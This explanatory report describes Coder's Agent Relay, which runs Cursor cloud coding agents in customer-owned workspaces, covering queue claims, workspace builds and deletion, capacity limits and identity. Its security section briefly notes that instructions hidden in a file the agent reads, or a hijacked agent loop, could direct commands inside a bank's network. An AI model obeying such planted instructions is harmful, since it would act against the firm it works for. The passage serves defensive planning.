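# Coder Agent Relay: running Cursor's cloud coding agents on a customer's own infrastructure

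## What Coder announced, and who the companies are

Coder Agent Relay lets coding agents from Cursor, an AI programming product, work on computers the customer controls. Coder, a company whose software runs development environments on customers' own infrastructure, announced it on 2 September 2026. The launch partner was SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX and owner of Cursor. Coder is aiming the product at banks, government and defence agencies, and large companies whose security rules keep source code away from outside suppliers.

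With Agent Relay, as Coder (2026) described it at launch, an agent runs commands and edits files on the customer's network, while Cursor continues to run the AI model and plan the work in its own cloud. Pertschuk described the same division for Cursor that day in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, writing that only the execution environment moves. This division determines most of what Agent Relay can and cannot do for a regulated firm.

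### Coding agents and where they run

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next. Suppose a developer at a bank types, "The currency-rounding test fails. Find out why and fix it." A program called the agent loop sends this request to an AI model, along with a list of available actions. The model first outputs a request to run the test. The loop has the command carried out and sends the error message back to the model, which then outputs a request to open the file where the error arose. The agent then changes a line and runs the test again. Once the test passes, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review and merge into the main code.

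Running the test, opening the file and changing the line are each a tool call, an action that the model requests and another program performs. Inference is running the model to produce its next output. Tool calls and inference can happen on different computers. With Agent Relay, the bank's file and test are on the bank's machine, while the model that interprets the error message runs in Cursor's cloud.

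A cloud agent is a coding agent that runs on a remote machine instead of the developer's laptop, so it keeps working after the developer shuts the laptop. Cursor normally gives each cloud agent its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the others. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, the agent has a full desktop and can control the mouse and keyboard, so it can start the program it is writing, click through it in a browser and leave screenshots or a video as evidence that the change works. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the programme for a talk by two of Cursor's engineering leads on 6 May 2026, gives the reasons for this design. Agents on a laptop compete for its resources, cannot check their own work and can handle only one or two tasks at a time.

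Cursor's own use of these agents has grown quickly. In that May programme, Anthropic said that cloud agents created more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally. By September the figure was more than 60%, Pertschuk wrote. Both figures come from Cursor and describe its own engineers, who are not typical users. They also don't measure the share of code that agents wrote, because a pull request can be anything from a one-line fix to a whole feature. Still, a doubling in about four months helps explain why buyers care where the agents run. An agent that opened most of a bank's pull requests would need access to much of the bank's code.

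### What each company sells

Coder's main product is the workspace, a development environment with the tools and code a programmer needs. It runs in the customer's cloud account or data centre. A platform team describes the environment once in Terraform, a language for defining infrastructure, and Coder builds copies on demand. The first users were human developers, but by December 2025 Coder was extending workspaces to AI agents, arguing that laptops cannot safely or consistently run people's work and agents' work side by side (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

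Cursor, whose corporate name is Anysphere, sells an AI code editor and accompanying agents. It trains some models itself, under the name Composer, and also offers models from other companies. Customers use Cursor for tasks such as rewriting old code in a new language, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026).

Agent Relay connects the two. When a developer starts a Cursor cloud agent and chooses to run it on the company's own machines, Agent Relay has Coder create a workspace for that session and delete it afterwards. Coder's joint product page with Cursor, *Cursor agents, self-hosted execution*, says that Coder supplies the workspaces, networking and governance, while Cursor supplies the coding experience and orchestrates the agents.

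Seth Shelnutt, Coder's vice president of engineering, explains in *Introducing Agent Relay* (2026) how the company arrived at this design. Coder first ran other vendors' command-line agents inside its workspaces, behind a common interface called AgentAPI. But AgentAPI never caught on as a standard, and recreating each agent's experience in a web app proved awkward. Coder then built its own agent, Coder Agents, whose loop runs on the customer's infrastructure, and Agent Relay, for firms that had already chosen another company's cloud agent and wanted to keep it.

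### From self-hosted agents to Grok Build

Cursor released a first version of self-hosted execution on 25 March 2026, before SpaceX owned the company. In *Self-hosted Cloud Agents*, Cursor promised customers that their code and tool execution would stay "entirely in your own network". It has since become more careful about this claim. In September, Pertschuk noted that tool call results go back to Cursor for inference and may contain code.

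On 21 April, a month after that first release, SpaceX and Cursor announced that SpaceX would help Cursor train models using SpaceX's large stock of AI chips. SiliconANGLE reported that the agreement also gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year and required it to pay $10 billion for the collaboration if it did not buy. Cursor had been in talks to raise $2 billion from investors at a valuation above $50 billion, but reportedly dropped the round because of the deal. On 14 August Cursor (2026) announced that the acquisition was complete and that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. OpenAI then set a 12 November deadline for cutting off Cursor's access to its models, but by December it had extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

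Agent Relay followed on 2 September. The same day, Cursor expanded its own feature, by then called Self-Hosted Machines, so that a company's supply of machines could grow and shrink with the queue of waiting agents. Coder presented the partnership as a way for both companies to enter a closed market together, with a joint sales effort. Cursor, by contrast, listed Coder as one of eight infrastructure partners, including Cloudflare and Daytona, and Pertschuk quoted representatives of five of the others but nobody from Coder. A firm can therefore run Cursor's agents on its own machines without Agent Relay. Coder adds the machinery for creating the environments and the rules that already apply to them.

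The names have changed since the launch. The press called SpaceX's AI unit xAI in the spring, and by September it was SpaceXAI. On 4 October Elon Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI. He was following President Trump, who had been pressing for "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the usual term, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Musk gave no date, but the unit was using the new name by 30 November, when it announced that Cursor would become Grok Build.

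xAI had already given that name, Grok Build, to a coding agent for the terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) dates its release to 14 May. Since November, Cursor's desktop app has been the Grok Build desktop app, with the terminal tool as its companion. Faisal (2026) reported in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the terminal tool now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software around the model that includes the agent loop. Agent Relay customers depend on the same harness, and the company has told users that their agent sessions will keep working as before, so the renaming should matter little to them. Coder's documentation still used the old names in late November. In what follows, Cursor means the product under either name, and SpaceXAI means the unit that owns it.

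### The argument about the deployment model

At the launch, Rob Whiteley, Coder's chief executive, said, "Enterprises never rejected AI agents. They rejected the deployment model." Shelnutt makes the argument more fully. A cloud agent normally reads the customer's code, runs commands and writes files on machines that the vendor controls. A bank that may not let source code, passwords or customer data leave its own network has to refuse such an agent, however capable it is. Shelnutt gives the example of a bank that has already paid for a cloud agent to tidy up old code and write tests, but whose security department will not let anyone switch it on. If execution moves inside the bank, the objection to the vendor's machines no longer applies, and the developers can use the tool they wanted.

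Shelnutt also said that large firms increasingly use agents from several vendors, and that a firm that builds its controls around one agent has to rebuild them for the next, which is a reason to put the controls in the underlying infrastructure. Shelnutt added that an audit trail is of little use if nobody can tell which employee an agent was working for. Along with this argument, Coder made specific promises at launch, including limits on what an agent can reach and a log of everything it does.

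The basic objection is real. The Next Web's *Coder launches Agent Relay with SpaceXAI*, an otherwise sceptical report, grants that keeping code and secrets on a bank's own machines answers it. But Coder offers little evidence of how widespread the objection is, and its bank is hypothetical. The launch statement relies on a projection by the research firm Gartner that 80% of enterprise software engineers will need new skills for generative AI by 2027, which has no bearing on why a security department rejects a product. Shelnutt also cited Coder's own assessment of 100 engineering organisations, in which 70% were running agents on infrastructure never designed for them and only 31% governed AI across the whole organisation. Those figures suggest that firms adopted agents before they had controls for them, but they don't measure how many firms refused an agent because of where it ran.

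Cursor also describes its customers in less stark terms than Coder does. Pertschuk wrote that the machines Cursor hosts, with their isolation and network controls, meet most teams' security requirements. According to Pertschuk, teams that bring their own machines generally do so because the agent needs direct access to internal services, the work needs special hardware such as Macs or graphics processors, or their build process is hard to package for Cursor's cloud. Two of those three reasons concern engineering convenience. Both accounts can be true, since Coder is describing the minority of firms that Cursor's hosted service does not satisfy, but the market "closed" to vendor-hosted tools may then be narrower than the launch statement implies.

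Coder's own statements are a harder problem for the argument. "The deployment model" covers both where the agent's commands run and where the loop and the model run, and Agent Relay changes only where the commands run. On 9 September, a week after the launch, Coder (2026) wrote that for highly regulated organisations and government agencies self-hosted execution "only solves part of the problem", because regulation, internal policy or a ban on outside connections may also restrict where the rest of the system runs. It recommended Coder Agents for those customers. Coder (2026) had drawn the same contrast in May, before the partnership, in answer to a question about how Coder Agents differed from tools such as Cursor's. It stressed that its own agent kept planning and orchestration inside the customer's environment, while many tools rely on the vendor's cloud for them.

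Yet banks, government agencies and defence programmes are the customers Coder named when it launched Agent Relay. The September post is a better guide to the design than the launch announcement. Agent Relay suits an organisation that will let the agent's reasoning run in a supplier's cloud, provided that the code runs on its own infrastructure. That will include some banks, but not an agency that forbids any outside connection, despite Coder's claim at launch of an air-gapped option.

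### Availability since the launch

At launch, Agent Relay was in private preview with design partners, who are customers that try an early version and help shape it. The Next Web noted that the announcement didn't include a price, a general availability date or any customer names.

The product has since entered beta and requires Coder's Premium licence, according to Coder's documentation page *Agent Relay*, which dates from 24 November at the latest. Coder advises customers to try it in a test deployment before giving it to developers for real work. The Cursor version also requires a Cursor Enterprise plan, according to Coder's *Agent Relay for Cursor*, so a customer must have contracts with both companies. Neither page gives a price.

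Coder does not appear to have published a dated announcement of the beta, but the move from private preview to beta falls within a window of about eleven weeks. *Coder launches Agent Relay for Cursor in private preview* (Lagonsin, 2026) still gave the earlier status on 9 September, although it follows the launch statement closely and may only be repeating it. Version numbers are firmer evidence. The beta needs version 2.39 of Coder's platform, and Coder (2026) had released only version 2.37 by 1 September, so the beta in its documented form must have come at least two releases after the launch. Coder also gives instructions for upgrading from "early access", which is consistent with the first customers having run an older version.

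Coder said at launch that it planned to add providers other than Cursor to Agent Relay, and by late November it listed Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, as a supported agent. In August, Anthropic (2026) had opened a public beta of its own equivalent of Self-Hosted Machines to business customers.

Neither Coder nor Cursor appears to have named an Agent Relay customer since the launch. The closest example is an unnamed "global financial institution" that Coder says cut the time to resolve compliance audits from months to minutes. Coder credited the improvement to Coder's existing identity and audit controls, which the institution could have used without running Cursor's agents.

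## How Cursor sends an agent's actions to a machine it does not own

Agent Relay relies on Self-Hosted Machines, the Cursor feature that sends a cloud agent's tool calls to computers the customer runs. Requests for an agent wait in a pool, a named queue that Cursor keeps. On the customer's side, a program called a controller watches the queue and starts machines as requests arrive. Each machine runs a worker, the Cursor program that carries out the tool calls. Cursor's *Team Pools*, the main guide to the feature for companies, describes a ready-made controller and explains how to write a different one. Agent Relay acts as the controller for customers who use Coder.

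### From a request to a running worker

The bank developer with the failing currency-rounding test starts by picking a pool in Cursor's web dashboard. The developer can also start the agent from the chat app Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub or the project tracker Linear by naming the pool in a message. The pool appears in the menu even when it has no machines, because Cursor keeps it registered after the last worker disconnects. This means the bank doesn't have to pay for idle machines.

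Cursor then adds the request to the queue. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents API*, the reference for programs that manage cloud agents, each entry has an identifier, the developer's user number, the time of the request, and labels such as the pool's name. It usually also includes the developer's email address, and it names the repository (a project's code and its history) if the developer chose one.

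The controller claims the request by sending Cursor two identifiers, one for the request and one for the worker that will serve it. The claim reserves the request while the controller creates a machine and starts the worker on it with the worker identifier from the claim. When the worker connects, Cursor matches its identifier to the claim and sends the worker the agent's tool calls.

A large firm may run several copies of its controller in case one fails, and two copies may find the same request at almost the same moment. Cursor rejects a second claim while the first is live, so the bank does not end up with two machines for one task. The controller must release its claim before giving the request to a different worker, and Cursor blocks the release while the agent is using the current worker. If the machine cannot start, perhaps because the bank has reached a quota, the controller can send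 a short explanation, which Cursor shows to the developer. If it sends none, the agent waits until the request times out.

Once the worker connects, Cursor sends it the agent's tool calls one after another. In a guide from Cursor's closed beta, archived by Tech Dev Notes (2026), an agent fixes an unreliable payment test. The worker reads the test file from disk, applies the model's fix and runs the test, which uses the company's private package registry and internal test database. It also runs the commands that save the change and open a pull request. The model needs each result to choose the next action, so the agent cannot continue while the connection is down.

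The queue and the claim are recent additions. In spring 2026, Cursor's *Self-Hosted Pool* showed customers only which workers were connected and which were busy, and included sample code for adding machines once 90% were in use. Firms therefore had to keep spare workers running. By September, according to Pertschuk, a controller could start a machine in response to a request already in the queue. Agent Relay needs this ability because it must know who made a request before it creates the machine. According to Coder, it matches the email address on the request to a Coder user and builds the workspace for that person.

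Cursor's ready-made controller still offers the older method, in which it keeps a set number of idle workers connected, makes no claims, and leaves Cursor to assign agents to them. Developers then don't have to wait for a new machine, but when a machine starts, nobody knows whose agent it will serve. Cursor's help article *Self-Hosted Machines* says that this controller is new and advises customers to treat any set-up that uses one as an early deployment. Agent Relay replaces the controller but depends on the same new interface.

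### Why an outbound connection is enough

A firewall usually blocks connections from outside unless the firm has opened an inbound port, a numbered channel on which a machine accepts them. It usually lets machines inside the network start connections to approved outside addresses and receive replies. The worker starts a connection to Cursor over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that browsers use, and keeps the connection open. Data can travel both ways over it, so Cursor can send a tool call whenever the model produces one.

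This makes the network team's job easier because the bank needs no inbound port, public address or virtual private network for the worker. It also gives attackers scanning the internet no new entry point. Cursor contrasts this with agents on its own machines. If those agents need to reach a customer's private code, Cursor connects into the customer's environment over a private link, which often requires inbound firewall rules.

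According to Cursor's documentation page *Self-Hosted Machines*, Cursor "never connects into your network". The worker does start the connection, but it executes what the server sends back, whereas a browser would display it. An outside service therefore chooses commands that run inside the bank, with the permissions of the worker's user account and access to whatever the machine can reach, which in the payment example included an internal database. A firewall that checks only where connections start cannot distinguish a command that tests the database from one that copies it, because both arrive encrypted over a connection the bank has approved.

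An attacker who took over Cursor's agent loop could use the same route. So could someone who hid instructions in a file that the agent reads, if the model followed them. The bank must protect itself by restricting the machine and the user account. It can also cut the agent off by blocking either of the two addresses that carry a session. According to Cursor, a worker needs both to start or continue one.

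Linux workers have an optional feature, the live workspace, that lets a developer open a terminal on the worker's machine from Cursor's desktop app and browse the agent's files. Cursor leaves it off by default. When a customer turns it on, the agent's owner gets this access, as do teammates if an administrator has allowed sharing. According to Cursor, the traffic uses the worker's existing outbound connection, so no inbound port opens. An outbound-only connection can therefore still allow remote access to the machine.

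### Keeping an accurate view of the queue

A controller with an out-of-date list would overlook waiting developers or try to serve requests that already have a worker. Cursor lets the controller keep its list current without downloading the whole list every few seconds. The controller first reads the complete list of waiting requests, then opens an event stream, a connection over which Cursor reports each change to the queue as it happens.

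Along with the list, Cursor returns a "stream cursor", a bookmark for the point in the stream at which it made the list. When the controller opens the stream from there, Cursor replays the changes since that point, then continues with new ones. Without the bookmark, the controller could miss a request that arrived after Cursor made the list but before the stream opened.

When the controller receives an event for a new request, it adds the request to its copy of the queue. It removes the request when it receives an event showing that a worker has claimed it or that it has expired. Other events cover agents whose machine has gone offline between messages. Each event has its own bookmark, so a controller that loses the connection can resume from the last event it processed.

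Cursor retries events that fail to send, but in rare cases it can lose one permanently. It advises treating the list, rather than the events, as the authoritative record of the queue. A controller may act on an event immediately, but it should replace its whole copy of the queue each time it reads a new list.

Each bookmark expires five minutes after the list it originally came from, even if the controller reconnects or receives more events. Cursor then returns a "410 Gone" error, and the controller has to start again with a new list. Cursor recommends requesting a new list about every five minutes rather than waiting for the error, with a little random variation so that many controllers don't do so at once. A service account, the non-human account a controller uses to connect, can have four streams open at a time.

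Under these rules, a lost event does little damage. If the controller misses a new request, the developer waits for the next list, which should come within about five minutes. If it misses a claim, it may try to claim a request that already has a worker. Cursor checks each claim against its own records and will reject that attempt, so a mistake in the controller's copy delays a request rather than assigning it to two workers. A controller that crashes can recover the queue from one new list, which suits Agent Relay because Coder describes it as keeping no state of its own.

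### Pools and the settings that govern them

A pool can serve particular repositories or any repository. In a repository-backed pool, as Cursor describes it, each request is labeled with the repository's name, and only a worker serving that repository can take it. The worker normally starts in a folder that already holds the code, so the agent doesn't have to download it. But a bank with hundreds of repositories would need workers prepared for each one. In the spring, Cursor offered only repository-backed pools, and every worker in them needed a copy of a repository before it could start.

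An any-repository pool matches requests by the pool's name alone, so the repositories named in a request do not affect which worker takes it. A bank that has to keep two departments' code apart must therefore use separate pools, or limit which repositories the credentials on each worker can open. Workers can start in an empty folder, and the agent or the customer's scripts then fetch the code. The worker can also fetch the requested GitHub repositories itself if the customer turns that option on. One request can cover several repositories, which helps when a change to one program requires a matching change in another.

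Two settings in Cursor's dashboard control whether agents use these pools. With Allow Self-Hosted Machines, developers can choose the company's machines, but an agent started without that choice runs in Cursor's cloud. With Require Self-Hosted Machines, every cloud agent must run on a machine outside Cursor's cloud. A bank that adopted Agent Relay because it isn't allowed to keep its code on a supplier's machines needs the stricter setting. Otherwise, if a developer forgets to pick a pool, Cursor could copy an entire repository to one of its own virtual machines.

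Even the stricter setting does not guarantee that an agent runs in a Coder workspace. Cursor's My Machines feature also lets individuals connect their own laptops or servers. If a developer names no pool and no pool worker can take the request, Cursor runs the agent on one of that developer's connected machines, though never on a colleague's. An administrator can reduce this risk by choosing a default pool. Requests sent to that pool wait for one of its workers and fail if none connects, rather than falling back to a personal machine.

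A developer can still name a personal machine, which overrides the default pool. Cursor permits personal machines whenever Allow Self-Hosted Machines is on, and Agent Relay needs that setting. Cursor's documented dashboard settings therefore don't confine agents to Coder workspaces. A bank that wants to confine them would have to stop developers from running workers elsewhere, for instance by controlling which software their laptops can run.

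Anyone can comment on a public GitHub repository, and a comment can start an agent. Cursor therefore lets only a repository's owners and collaborators send an agent to the company's machines this way. Otherwise, a stranger's comment could trigger commands inside the company's network.

### How many agents can run at once

A pool worker serves one agent at a time. It cannot take other agents while it waits for a follow-up message, and when its claim ends, it shuts down instead of taking a new one. The limit on workers therefore also limits how many agents the pool can serve at once. With My Machines, by contrast, several agents can share one personal machine.

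In spring 2026, Cursor allowed 10 workers per user and 50 per team. It raised the limits to 200 per user and 1,000 per team on 2 September, the day Coder announced Agent Relay, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation. Under the old team limit, a bank with 1,000 developers on one team could have run agents for one in twenty of them at a time. The new limit allows one agent each, but the team would reach it sooner if some developers ran several at once. The limit applies to all connected workers, including those waiting for follow-up messages.

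Coder gives the same figures of 200 and 1,000, as do Cursor's guide to pools and its help article, but Cursor's overview page gives 10,000 both per user and per team. The higher figure may reflect a later increase that the other pages don't yet include. For now, 1,000 is the safer number for planning, and a firm that expects to need more should confirm its limit with Cursor before relying on it.

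## How Agent Relay builds, keeps and deletes a workspace

Agent Relay monitors Cursor's queue on behalf of a Coder customer and provides a workspace for each request it claims. Coder describes it as a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background. It runs separately from Coder's control plane, the central server that manages users and workspaces, and logs in to it with a service account. Agent Relay requests a workspace from the control plane, and a Coder process called a provisioner builds it by running the template, the Terraform code that describes the workspace. Provisioners also delete the workspaces.

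Agent Relay keeps no state. Coder records which workspaces exist and who owns them, so an administrator who replaces a broken copy of Agent Relay has no database to restore. The worker in the workspace connects directly to Cursor, so tool calls don't pass through Agent Relay. If Agent Relay crashed, agents already at work should be able to continue, but new requests would wait and finished workspaces would stay up until it was running again.

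### One session from claim to deletion

Each pool in Agent Relay connects one Cursor pool to one template in one Coder organization. An organization is a division of a Coder installation with its own members and templates. When the bank developer picks a pool in Cursor, this also determines which template Coder uses.

Agent Relay claims the request and has Coder build a workspace in the developer's name. Once the workspace is running, a module that Coder supplies for the template starts the Cursor worker. In Coder's sample template, the module reports the worker's state every ten seconds. Agent Relay uses these reports to determine when to delete the workspace.

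According to Coder, the worker does not clone repositories or switch branches. The bank can include a copy of the developer's code in the image (the prepared disk contents from which the machine starts), or have a script or the agent fetch it. If the template has setup scripts, the administrator should make the module wait for them, or the agent may start running tests before the necessary tools are ready.

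After the agent fixes the test, the worker waits an hour for another message. If the developer sends one, the agent continues in the same workspace. Otherwise, the worker exits and Agent Relay has Coder delete the workspace.

### Deadlines for starting a workspace

By default, a workspace has 10 minutes to build, and an administrator can raise this deadline to at most 15. The clock runs from when Agent Relay claims the request until the build succeeds, so it includes time spent waiting for a free provisioner but not the time the worker then takes to start. If the deadline passes, Agent Relay deletes the workspace, and the developer sees a chat message that the build "exceeded the spawn budget".

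Agent Relay also has a startup grace period, 15 minutes by default, which starts when Coder creates the build. If a workspace has finished building but its worker has reported no state when the period ends, Agent Relay treats the session as failed. A nine-minute build therefore leaves about six minutes for the setup scripts and the worker. If an administrator raises the build deadline to 15 minutes without extending the grace period, workspaces could build in time and then fail almost at once.

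Setting the build deadline to zero turns it off, but the grace period still applies. Agent Relay deletes any workspace that is still building after the longer of the two limits, so a stuck build cannot hold a request forever.

Coder says slow templates are the most common reason sessions don't start. It recommends downloading images to the host machines in advance, avoiding persistent disks, and putting Cursor's command-line program in the image instead of installing it each time.

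### When many developers start agents at once

A template that builds quickly enough for one developer can miss the deadline when ten developers start builds at once. According to Coder's *External provisioners*, each provisioner runs only one build at a time, so the other builds wait until a provisioner is free.

Suppose Agent Relay claims ten requests at once. Each build takes four minutes, the deadline is ten minutes and the bank has two free provisioners. The provisioners finish two workspaces at minute 4 and two more at minute 8, then start another two that would be ready at minute 12. At minute 10, the deadline passes and Agent Relay deletes those two unfinished workspaces and the four still waiting for a provisioner. Four sessions start and six fail.

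With ten provisioners, all ten workspaces are ready at minute 4. Five would also be enough, because each could finish two builds before the deadline. In a burst like this, the number of sessions that can start is the number of provisioners multiplied by the number of complete builds that fit within the deadline:

sessions started = provisioners × ⌊deadline ÷ build time⌋ = 2 × ⌊10 ÷ 4⌋ = 4

The brackets mean rounding down, and the result cannot exceed the number of requests. Raising the deadline to its 15-minute maximum would let each provisioner finish three builds, but this would prevent only two of the six session failures. Cutting the build time to just under two minutes would prevent all six.

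A real burst could be worse than this, because the provisioners may have other work. Coder uses the same queue to create, stop and delete all users' workspaces, so agents' builds compete with human developers' builds and with deletions of old workspaces. An administrator can set aside some provisioners for agents by tagging them and giving the agents' templates the same tag. Untagged jobs, such as building a human developer's ordinary workspace, then cannot use those provisioners.

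Agent Relay runs at most ten builds at a time for each pool. Coder recommends ten provisioners per pool, plus some spare capacity for deletions, so a bank with four pools would need more than 40. At four minutes per build, each pool could start up to 150 sessions an hour. Coder doesn't specify whether Agent Relay claims an eleventh request immediately or leaves it in Cursor's queue until a build finishes. The ten-minute deadline starts when Agent Relay claims the request, so claiming it immediately would use up some of that time waiting. A firm that expects large bursts should test this before relying on the limit.

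### Prebuilt workspaces

Coder can also build workspaces before anyone asks for them. Coder's *Prebuilt workspaces* explains that an administrator adds a preset (a named set of parameter values) to the template and chooses how many matching workspaces Coder should keep ready. A placeholder user owns them at first. When a session needs one, Coder transfers it to the developer, renames it and runs Terraform again with the new details, then builds a replacement.

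Prebuilt workspaces are an option that the customer has to configure and pay for, although at launch Coder described "using prebuilt workspaces for a warm start" as part of how Agent Relay works. A prebuilt workspace reserves processing power, memory and storage even before anyone claims it (Coder, 2025). The administrator has to prebuild enough workspaces for the sessions that start together, because once developers have claimed them all, the next session waits for an ordinary build.

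Keeping workspaces ready also uses provisioner time. Coder's example for Agent Relay replaces unclaimed workspaces every hour, since Cursor rejects workers whose software is out of date. If a bank kept ten workspaces ready around the clock and nobody claimed any, hourly replacement would mean 240 builds a day. At four minutes each, the builds would take 16 hours of provisioner time, before counting the deletions. A schedule can reduce both running time and provisioner time. Keeping the workspaces only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays would cut each workspace's running time from 168 hours a week to 55.

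A mistake in the preset can waste all of this spending. Coder assigns a prebuilt workspace to a session only if every parameter fixed in the preset matches a value in Agent Relay's request. The request contains the values that the administrator set for the pool, but not the template's defaults. Suppose that a template has a region and a processor count, which defaults to four. If the pool's configuration sets only the region, but the preset fixes both the region and four processors, the request never matches because it contains no processor count. This happens even though a workspace built from the request would have four processors. The prebuilt workspaces sit unused, and every developer waits for a new one to be built.

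The administrator can fix this by removing the processor count from the preset or adding it to the pool's settings. A preset must also include every parameter the template requires, so the safest arrangement is to set all the required values in the pool and repeat exactly those values in the preset.

Even when a prebuilt workspace is correctly matched, Terraform destroys its machine and creates another during the transfer if the template puts the owner's name in a property that the infrastructure cannot change on an existing machine. The developer then waits for the build that the prebuilt workspace was supposed to avoid. According to a version of Coder's guide written before version 2.23 of its platform, prebuilt workspaces were also limited to an installation's default organization. A firm that plans to give agents a separate organization would need to check whether that restriction still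 applies.

### How Agent Relay decides what to delete

The part of Agent Relay that removes workspaces is called the reaper. It acts on the state that the module reports from inside each workspace:

| Reported state | Meaning | What the reaper does |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The module has not recorded a state yet | Keeps the workspace, but fails it after the startup grace period |
| Idle | The workspace has no credential for a Cursor session | Keeps it |
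| Working | The worker is running, with or without a session | Keeps it |
| Serving | The worker is running and has a session | Keeps it |
| Orphaned | The worker has disappeared without recording an exit | Fails it |
| Done | The worker has exited and recorded an exit code | Deletes it if the code is 0, a normal release; otherwise fails it |
| Failed | The worker could not start | Fails it |

Both deleting and failing a workspace remove it. When the reaper fails a workspace, Agent Relay also records the failure in its logs and metrics, and Cursor shows an error if the developer is still waiting for the agent. The module's own logs are in the workspace and are removed with it. An administrator can set a delay before removal to give someone time to read those logs and find out why a worker crashed.

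An "idle" workspace here is one with no session credential, such as an unclaimed prebuilt workspace or one that somebody created by hand, not one whose agent is waiting for its next message. The reaper has to leave idle workspaces alone. When a session claims a prebuilt workspace, the template may run its setup scripts again before starting the worker. If those scripts fail, the state stays idle, so Agent Relay neither reports a failure nor deletes the workspace, although a developer is waiting for it. A firm that uses prebuilt workspaces therefore needs its own check for claimed ones that remain idle, and someone has to clean them up.

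### The hour after the agent finishes

The one-hour wait starts when the agent finishes its turn, whether or not the developer closes the chat. A follow-up within that hour goes to the same workspace, with the files as the agent left them, and the hour restarts when the agent finishes its next turn. Administrators can choose a different period for each pool. Agent Relay logs a warning if the period is shorter than five minutes. A value of zero turns off automatic release.

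This conflicts with the bank example in Coder's launch post, in which "the workspace is destroyed the moment the session ends", unless the session includes the hour of waiting. To a developer, the work ends when the agent delivers its answer, but the machine is still running then, with the bank's code and possibly some credentials on it. A security team should plan for that hour or shorten it.

Coder also said at launch that each environment was "scoped to a single task", but the documented design gives each agent conversation its own workspace. If a developer asks for a different task in the next message, the agent would carry it out in the same workspace, with any files and running programs left over from the first task.

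The wait can also account for most of the computing bill. Suppose a bank's developers start 100 sessions an hour, each takes five minutes and nobody sends a follow-up. Every workspace then runs for 65 minutes after its build, so the bank has about 108 workspaces running on average, but only about eight are doing any work. With a ten-minute wait, the total falls to 25. Waiting workers also count toward Cursor's team limit. However, a shorter wait means more developers will come back to find their workspace gone.

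### What a late follow-up loses

If the developer replies after the worker has exited, Agent Relay has Coder build another workspace with the same name and owner. The agent still has the conversation, because Cursor stores it, but the new workspace has a clean disk, so any work the agent had not pushed (uploaded) to the shared repository is lost. Stopping the old workspace would have preserved any persistent disk, but deleting it destroys all its resources, according to Coder's guide to the workspace lifecycle.

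In the currency-rounding example, the agent might finish its fix at noon and report that the test passes. At half past one, the developer asks it to open a pull request. The conversation describes the fix, but the new copy of the code still has the bug. The agent has to notice this, make the change again and rerun the test. This takes a few minutes for a one-line fix. Redoing a long refactoring could take hours, and the second version may differ from the one the developer read about.

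A bank can avoid losing code by instructing agents to push their work to a separate branch at the end of every turn. A new workspace still has to download packages and rebuild the program.

Cursor has a more complete solution, called hibernation. Pertschuk introduced it as a way to avoid both paying for an idle machine and waiting the several minutes an agent may need to rebuild its workspace. Under Cursor's instructions, the customer's controller takes a snapshot of the machine when the worker exits, then stops it. When a follow-up arrives, Cursor puts the request back in the queue with the old worker's identifier. The controller restores the snapshot and starts a worker with that identifier, and the agent continues with its files intact.

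Each pool has a reconnect window, which is zero by default. According to Cursor's technical reference, the window opens when the developer's reply arrives and limits how long the controller has to bring the machine back. A developer could therefore reply the next day, if the customer had kept the snapshot. If the machine doesn't return in time, Cursor offers the request to any worker in the pool. Pertschuk's post instead gives the impression that the developer must reply within the window.

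Agent Relay does not appear to support hibernation. Coder documents no snapshot setting for it, and the reaper deletes the workspace when the worker exits normally, which is when Cursor tells customers to take the snapshot. Setting a reconnect window in Cursor would not help, because the old disk no longer exists. Some of Cursor's other infrastructure partners offer hibernation. Pertschuk quotes Ayush Kulkarni, a product manager for Amazon's Lambda service, as saying that Lambda's machines suspend when idle and resume "with full state". A bank whose developers often return to an agent hours later therefore has a practical reason to compare Agent Relay with the alternatives.

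The closest substitute within Agent Relay is a longer wait, but the bank then pays for the running machine, and Coder may stop it anyway. Many Coder customers save money with autostop, which shuts workspaces down at a set time. Coder warns that this happens even if a coding agent is still working in the background. Agent Relay can postpone autostop while a session is attached, but only if the template includes an extra setting, and never beyond the template's maximum running time. A stopped workspace that someone restarts no longer has a credential for its Cursor session. Its state is then idle, so the reaper leaves it running.

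### One relay per set of pools, one template per pool

Cursor's claim system lets several copies of a controller share a queue safely, but Coder supports only one Agent Relay for a given set of pools. A bank therefore cannot run a second copy as a backup and must rely on restarting the first one quickly. It can split its pools between two relays so that a crash stops new sessions in only some pools. A single relay can also serve pools for both Cursor and Claude Code. The bank then has less software to run, but a crash affects more developers.

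Agent Relay cannot choose a template based on the repository named in a request. If a bank's payment system needs one set of tools and its risk models need another, the administrator must either put both sets in one template or create two pools. With two general-purpose pools, the developer has to pick the right one, because either accepts requests for any repository.

The administrator can avoid that risk for an important repository by giving it a pool of its own. Cursor then lists the pool under the repository's name, and the template's image can already contain the code and the tools to build it. The administrator must also set the worker to start in the folder that holds the code, because otherwise it usually starts in the user's home folder.

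Giving each repository its own pool becomes expensive when there are hundreds of them. One Cursor key can serve at most four pools, and Agent Relay won't start if the configuration exceeds that limit. Each pool also adds ten to the recommended number of provisioners and, if it uses prebuilt workspaces, needs its own supply of idle machines. A large bank would probably do better with dedicated pools for a few busy repositories and a general pool for the rest. Sessions in the general pool take longer to begin work because each one has to fetch its code.

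## Whose identity and credentials the agent uses

A coding agent needs an account on each system it uses, including the Git host, the server that stores the bank's repositories. The easiest arrangement is one account for all agents. But if 50 developers' agents push code as "ai-agent" and one change breaks a payment calculation, the bank can't tell from the Git host which developer asked for the change. The bank also can't restrict payments code to the payments team's agents, because every agent logs in as the same user.

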